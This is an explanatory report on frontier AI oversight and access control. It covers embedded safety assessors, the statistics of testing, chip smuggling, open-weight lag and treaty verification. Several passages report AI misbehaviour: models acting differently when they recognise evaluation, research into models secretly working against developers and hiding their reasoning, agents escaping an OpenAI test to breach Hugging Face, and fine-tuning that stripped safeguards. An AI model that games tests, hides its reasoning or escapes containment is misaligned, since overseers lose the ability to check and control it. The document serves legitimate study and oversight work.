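Anthropic compares the system to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic can end METR's access unless Congress passes an audit law that prevents it.

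#### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI published its own principles for assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they included time for the company to fix problems before the results came out. A short delay makes sense if the finding would help an attacker, but a long one would leave customers using a model with a known danger.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms vary, and none of the agreements matches METR's with Anthropic.

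| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, mostly limited to pre-approved staff |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
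| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought, records of past training and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and can ask for redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including any problems with internal models that the public won't learn about. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so Transluce couldn't have published a warning about it under these terms.

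Apollo's evaluators can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. But they may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited their conclusions. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

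Several safety researchers say OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI fired him, calls the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

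Korbak knows the company well, but he has just lost his job there. Transluce is a more telling source because it agreed to the terms and still says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks critics should welcome the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but also say plainly that they fall short of the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

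Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Lack of money may be the easiest of these problems to solve, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator, which raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a company can still release a model after its evaluators have reported a serious danger.

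### What a good result can't prove

A company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse to take part in testing. Testers can download an open-weight model without permission, but by then criminals can download it too.

Even a cooperative company can't get proof that its model is safe. Suppose a model behaves badly at random in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it behaves well in all of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5%, then p is roughly:

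p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean results. Attackers also look for whatever makes a model fail, rather than using it at random.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which may be false. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If a model behaves perfectly in the 80% of tests it recognises, but misbehaves 1% of the time in the rest and in ordinary use, it will fail only 0.2% of its tests. That is a fifth of its rate in ordinary use, and running more of the same tests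 won't reveal the difference.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using realistic tasks and tools. They can also read its reasoning, which may show that it suspects it is being tested. Among other questions, Apollo is investigating at OpenAI whether reasoning about subverting the developer would be detectable at all. If models learned to hide such reasoning, evaluators would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

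Testing is still useful, because a single successful attack in a test can justify delaying a release, whatever the other results.

### Keeping a test contained

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests. In November, California sued OpenAI and described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

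Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only six days at OpenAI in total, and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said researchers lacked good methods for understanding what large groups of agents were doing. Evaluators could therefore struggle to notice a similar escape as it happened.

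Outside testers have had problems too. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests by AISI and by Irregular, a security company. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

AISI's choice shows why containment is difficult. A sealed environment protects outsiders, but testers may learn little from it about how an agent would behave online, and the agent may notice that the setting is artificial. Testers can compromise by copying the websites and services the agent needs and blocking access to the real internet. If a test needs a live connection, someone has to watch it and be able to cut it off immediately.

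Sharing unreleased models with more testers also gives thieves more places to attack. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, but they then depend on the company they are assessing for their equipment.

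## How far access to frontier AI can be restricted

To use a frontier model, a person needs a copy of its weights, an account with a company that hosts it, or the chips and know-how to train a rival model. A government could try to withhold any of these. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI has nothing as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. They are probably right that a government can't deny access permanently, but it can still delay access by a few months to several years.

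### Smuggled chips

Chips ought to be the easiest of these to control. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. At the end of 2025, five American companies held about 71% of the world's total AI computing power.

Smugglers have nevertheless moved many chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

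Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first took public allegations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for false claims and failed deliveries, then raised it to account for unnoticed smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

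Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI's best guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the share were 10%, the known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling as if it were 80%.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at about 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

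Even Epoch AI's low figure is nine times the 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. But a developer has to connect the chips before training on them, and many Chinese sellers trade in small lots. Reporters in 2024 found sellers who handled a few dozen chips a month, and one whose customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

American prosecutors allege a much bigger operation, in which employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The courts have yet to test the allegations.

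#### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as the IAEA does to calculate unaccounted-for nuclear material, leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips.

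The gap doesn't show where the chips went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's AI hardware had left his country, where the company has a subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed says it takes compliance seriously and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. It hasn't disclosed how many it owns.

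The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. By mid-November 2026 the authorities had disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Developers can train several generations of models in the time the investigation has taken.

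Trade records offer another way to look for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs data can't show what was inside each server, but smugglers would have to falsify the records of both countries to hide the gap.

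Enforcement has increased. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in one case, including a Chinese executive whose companies bought 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. The United States has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. These cases should make smuggling riskier and more expensive, but prosecutors can't undo computing already done on the chips.

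### Rented chips and approved sales

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice Epoch AI still described as generally legal in April 2026. A data centre called A201 is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best servers, and will reportedly supply a Chinese technology company. It should now need a licence, because it would be well over the limit of about 750 H100s in the American rule of November 2026.

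There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs cloud companies to check their customers, because otherwise it can't know how China uses compute or gets around the rules.

Governments can also change their minds about who may buy chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Lau and colleagues note that both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

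An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. If most of the approved chips were H200s, delivering them would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. None of them had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing was also promoting Chinese alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The approvals therefore show only how much access Washington was willing to give.

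### What China can make

Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually, but Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip designer, is still far behind. Its most powerful chip has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Huawei's output is small too. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if Huawei can't get foreign high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor and is Huawei's main bottleneck. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei will make about 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026, a figure the Hudson Institute cites.

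Huawei struggles to make enough good AI chips while Nvidia keeps improving its own. It does not lack demand, and reportedly expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would shorten China's lag, but for now chip controls have a margin of years, provided that exporters keep chipmaking machines and components out of China as well as finished chips.

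### How quickly a compute threshold decays

Know-how is harder to withhold than hardware because researchers publish papers and move between companies. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth of its starting level after:

years = log 10 ÷ log r

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training before it can help a novice carry out a serious attack. The same capability would need only 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. The number of chips needed would fall from the 32,000 in the earlier example to 750, roughly the American limit on rented chips, after 3.4 years at the slower rate or 2.1 years at the faster one.

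A regulator could lower the threshold at the same rate, but would first have to measure that rate. This is difficult because better algorithms, better data and imitation of other models can all look like greater efficiency.

Training compute is also a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0 and was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, released three months later, scored 142.2 with about an eighth as much compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not R1, although their scores were nearly equal. The comparison can't give a yearly rate of progress, since the companies may have started with different methods and data.

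Several leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 were trained with only about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1,600 H100s for 90 days. That is less than a thousandth of China's computing power, as implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Even 750 rented chips could finish the run in about six and a half months. Developers need more chips to run experiments and serve customers, but the small size of these training runs helps explain how China can be years behind in chipmaking yet only months behind in models.

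#### Why the leaders also benefit

Better algorithms help leading developers as well as those who are behind. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach an existing level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer get better performance from the compute it already has. A company with the most compute can therefore use the same improvement to reach new capabilities first.

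Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, both can use the same methods, and efficiency improves threefold a year. The follower matches the leader's current model in 2.1 years. By then the leader has improved by the same factor and still has a tenfold advantage.

If both companies also quadruple their training compute each year, roughly the recent rate at the frontier, compute and efficiency together grow twelvefold a year. The follower then matches the leader's current model in 11 months. The leader's proportional advantage is the same, but defenders have less than half as long to prepare for any given capability.

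For this reason, Pilz, Heim and Brown want the largest developers to test their models for new dangers and share what they find, while governments prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. The calculation assumes that both companies learn the best methods at the same time, but a leading company can keep its own secret, which would lengthen the delay.

### How far open-weight models trail

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on Epoch AI's index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

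The delay is somewhat longer for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need an expert with at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

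The longer figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks, which had no defenders who might notice an attack. But the institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated how far behind they were.

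#### One model, four delays

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, found that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. Other tests suggest a gap of two months to more than seven.

| Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
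| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |

Developers can choose tests on which their models do well, or train on material that resembles public test questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on one public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

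Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that a few of CAISI's benchmarks have a huge effect on the overall score. It adds that both CAISI and Epoch AI test programming with simple, standard tools rather than the specialised software that developers train their models to work in.

The measured gap between closed and open models also depends on the choice of dates. OpenAI's o1-preview passed one test threshold in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed it 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?* asks whether that gap should be assigned to the date o1-preview appeared or the date R1 caught up. Someone preparing for an attack needs to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, which nobody can measure until they have done so. The usual figures also start from public release, although the developer may have had the model internally for months before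 then.

#### When an older model is dangerous enough

In July 2026 British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi never achieved the most serious kind of success, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

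But Kimi completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A 10% success rate might be enough for an attacker with hundreds of potential victims.

A later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability in October 2026. It could still produce working attacks on the Firefox browser, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Firefox's developers publish repaired code before users receive the update, and the model used that code to work out how to exploit the original flaw. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Browser developers could shorten the time between publishing a repair and users installing it, which would help against attacks by any model.

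Running open models is also becoming cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. That is faster than the couple of years Toner gave, though her figure was for a capability that first needs a world-class cluster.

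### Copying a model without permission

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can help a developer catch up sooner without stealing weights. The developer might give the other model difficult programming problems and train its own model only on the answers that work. Its model can then learn useful methods that the developer would have taken much longer to discover.

Charging for access does little to stop an imitator from training a model on another model's answers. If the host charged $15 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000. If the imitator spread its questions over 1,000 accounts, each account would send only 1,000, much like an ordinary business customer. The host would have to link the accounts, perhaps through their payment details or the pattern of their questions.

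Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi's weak hacking results support the accusation. Distillation could produce such results because hosted models refuse many hacking requests, leaving an imitator with few good answers to learn from. But training a model mainly for other kinds of work could also produce them, and the British and American testers did not conclude that the results supported the accusation.

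If refusals do weaken imitations, a host's safeguards limit what competitors can learn from the model as well as what customers can do with it. But safeguards can't remove the general reasoning and programming skills that make the model worth imitating, and those skills are also useful for hacking.

Theft would eliminate the delay for a thief with enough hardware to run the model. The 800-gigabyte file of weights in the earlier example could be sent over a one-gigabit connection in less than two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from those machines to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take about a week, giving security staff more time to notice. An employee with a portable drive could avoid that limit, so developers also need the physical security and staff vetting that Belfield describes.

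### Deciding who gets an account

A company that hosts its own model can admit users in stages. It first gives the most capable version to a small group of organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as a browser maker or a bank's security team. It watches how they use the model, closes the accounts of those who break the rules, and admits more users as its safeguards improve. The public may get a version that refuses dangerous requests.

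OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing combine identity checks, monitoring and the power to withdraw access, according to Biometric Update. Each company sets its own rules, so a researcher might qualify with one but not the other. The checks can require sensitive information about a person's nationality, employer and qualifications. Anthropic had to shut out every user in June 2026 because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

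Staged access gives defenders a head start. If only vetted users have a model for three months, and an open-weight competitor appears four months after the public release, defenders have seven months. Imitators may also have to wait for the public release to collect the model's answers to train on. But developers training a similar model independently won't be delayed, and one of them may publish its weights during those three months.

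Careful hosts also have to watch for people who use someone else's account or set up a respectable-looking company. Customers can also misuse services that let them retrain a hosted model. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, with ten training examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. The host can inspect the training examples, test the retrained model and withdraw it.

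A host can control access only to its own model. If five companies offer similar capabilities and one does few checks, criminals will try that one. Staged access therefore works best when a capability is new and only one or two companies have it, which is also when defenders most need time.

### Whether the delay is long enough

Restrictions on frontier AI now delay the spread of chip manufacturing by years but the spread of model capabilities by only months. Open-weight models have mostly caught up with closed ones within four to eight months, despite export controls on chips. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but the figures don't measure how much they contributed.

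The chip advantage still matters in rivalry between great powers. A country with far more computing power can run more experiments, serve more users and train larger models. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, so a rival has to keep obtaining chips to keep up. Belfield's proposal to trade chips for inspections also requires only that manufacturers renew their lead with each generation of chips.

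Keeping a particular hacking technique from criminals is different, because they need only one adequate model and can use it indefinitely. A delay of several months is useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. A browser company can fix a flaw and update its users' browsers within weeks, but a hospital may need much longer to replace equipment that nobody can update, so work on the slower defences has to start before the capability appears.

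The dispute between supporters and critics of access controls would be easier to settle if testers recorded the following dates for each dangerous capability:

- when the first closed model had it
- when vetted defenders could use that model
- when the first downloadable model had it
- when a model on ordinary consumer hardware had it
- when defenders had protected most of the likely targets

Testers would need to use private tasks, give every model the same tools, and try equally hard to get the best performance from each. A short restriction would be enough if defenders regularly finished before the downloadable model appeared. If they regularly finished years later, even a successful restriction on models would leave a long period of danger.

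These records could also help to test the American chip controls. If controls tightened and Chinese models fell further behind on tasks where they had been keeping pace, that would be evidence that the controls worked. But testers would have to include Chinese models that are available only through a host, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Otherwise, the controls could appear to have worked when Chinese companies had only stopped publishing their best weights.

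## Whether compliance can be checked and enforced

Export controls and staged access slow the spread of frontier AI without needing a rival's consent. A treaty would require more, because each government would have to limit its own developers and rely on the others to do the same. For that to work, someone has to detect breaches and make violators stop. The IAEA detects breaches but leaves most enforcement to governments. Inspectors could probably learn to detect breaches by the largest AI projects within a few years. Making a powerful country stop is much harder, and better inspection does little to help.

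### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what checking compliance with a treaty would involve. The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It deals only with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so inspectors could leave small companies and home computers alone.

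Companies would first declare which chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

1. The declarations are accurate. A company that declares one model hasn't secretly trained a different one.
2. The declared models follow the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
3. Known data centres aren't doing large amounts of undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or many small ones working together.

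If all four are true, there has been no large violation. But a violator needs only one weak check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, a forbidden model 85%, undeclared work at a known site 80%, and a hidden data centre 30%. A rational violator would build the hidden data centre, so the treaty's detection rate would be about 30%, and improving the other three checks wouldn't raise it.

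More evidence about hidden data centres would. If inspectors had three independent sources, each with a 30% chance of exposing one, the chance that at least one source succeeded would be:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence about compliance, three of them technical. The first is security features built into the chips. Second, inspectors could install network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and check whether the data fits the declared work. Third, they could attach power meters and similar sensors, then rerun random pieces of the declared training on their own computers to see whether they get roughly the same result.

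The sensors would support a calculation much like the IAEA's material accounts:

unexplained computing = measured chip-hours − chip-hours that the declared work needs

A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the measurement could be wrong by 10%, about 22 million chip-hours could go undetected. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. These sensors would therefore suit a treaty that limited only the largest runs. Reducing the error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

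The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. They rely on the large number of people involved in a frontier model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Inspectors could meet employees regularly, show them part of what their employer had declared, and offer rewards for reporting a lie. Interviewers could look for contradictions between colleagues' accounts. Intelligence services wouldn't need the suspected country's cooperation.

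These methods could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could limit a secret project to a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance. As AI agents take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to expose a violation, although someone will still have to run the company and maintain the machines.

Hiding from one source can also expose a government to another. A government might put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could talk. But a good counterintelligence service might defeat whistleblowers, interviewers and foreign spies together. If three sources tend to fail together, their combined chance of detecting a violation is much lower than the 66% in the example.

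Most of the technology for checking compliance isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and in early 2025 they found little or no work on most of the specific problems. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes, however, that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without revealing secrets.

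According to the *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. But counting the chips doesn't show what they are computing.

### Auditors with access to everything

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think governments can solve that problem without new technology. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with physical access to offices and data centres. The inspectors could read the companies' messages, work logs, code and computing records, but couldn't change anything.

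Companies already keep most of these records, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power, ask staff what those jobs were for, and use AI agents to search the rest. They could check rules that can't be checked by measuring power use, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised, or a ban on further training that makes a model much more capable.

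METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have a limited version of this access, but Anthropic invited them and can make them leave. Having Chinese officials in the same offices would be very different.

#### Trade secrets

One objection is that no government would show its rival so much. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway, because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a foreign intelligence service can bribe employees or break into the network.

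This reply is only partly convincing. A spy gets some of the secrets, at some risk, while an inspector with access to every file could get nearly all of them. Inspectors might also learn about unfixed software flaws that a model had found. In September 2026 the White House didn't want even British testers to see new American models before its own officials had. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, favours adopting one but lists the possible leak of sensitive information among the disadvantages.

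#### Secret projects

Whole-lab inspection can reveal a lot about the companies inspectors visit, but much less about projects elsewhere. To find such projects, Choussat and Khoja propose looking for missing chips. The main manufacturers would hand over their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity records would provide a further check.

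That might work for chips made after the treaty began. For older chips, the accounts would start with a large gap, because the high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million, or 40 times the number in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. China could narrow the range by declaring what it has, but inspectors would have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

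A secret project would also need skilled researchers, and inspectors might notice if a company's best people disappeared. The problem of hidden data centres should shrink as old chips become outdated. But in the treaty's first years they would probably be its weakest point, and whole-lab inspection does the least to address them.

### When the evidence is unclear

A gap in the accounts could come from a violation, a broken sensor or careless bookkeeping. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the data centre. Inspectors would also have to work out whether the government was responsible, or only a cloud company or one of its customers. If a government could clearly have noticed a violation but didn't report it, inspectors could treat that as a sign that it was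 involved.

All of this takes time, and a violator may not need much. Nuclear negotiators use the term breakout time for how long a country would take to get a weapon once it decided to build one. A simplified version for AI is:

breakout time = compute needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip)

| Chips available | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | About 90 days |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |
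| 500,000 | About 6 days |

A country that kept 500,000 chips in legal, fully inspected data centres could tell the inspectors to leave and finish the training run within a week, if it could make that many chips work together efficiently. Everyone would know about the violation, but that would not stop it, so fast detection is not enough if the treaty leaves huge training clusters intact. As a possible remedy, Choussat and Khoja mention altering some data centres so that they can run models but not train them from scratch.

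### Iran

Around the turn of the century, Iran broke an inspected agreement by secretly starting an illegal nuclear programme. Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation, and the case went to the UN Security Council, which backed sanctions. Wasil recounts that the sanctions led to negotiations, and Iran agreed to shrink its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for an end to the sanctions.

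The Iran nuclear deal took effect in 2016 and aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, arguing that it was too generous and too hard to verify, and brought back American sanctions. The deal then weakened, although the other governments continued to support it.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to cooperate over material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and then withdrew its staff, according to its report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

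Miles Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* points out that almost nobody doubted the inspectors' main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Brundage, who also co-wrote the working paper on verification, supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because the world has only one TSMC and one ASML. But he concludes that such an agency couldn't resolve a crisis when a country decides it is safer breaking the rules.

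Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, but they couldn't establish whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. Similarly, AI inspectors could track the ten largest data centres much more easily than the thousand largest, and they might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up research. Such a change could take minutes, although Brundage says nobody knows whether the most dangerous steps would be that quick.

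The inspectors know much less about Iran now than they did before the attacks. They had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant in Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). They also can't say what happened to about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the agency had access only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. It couldn't conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons work, though that isn't evidence that Iran has diverted any.

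Diplomacy hasn't restored the inspections. Iran agreed to a plan for them in September 2025. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3 to demand a full account of the uranium, with Russia and China against, according to Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster. Iran cancelled the plan the same day. After the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2026, Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports. They lost 11 to 2 because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, though they could use it to block sanctions.

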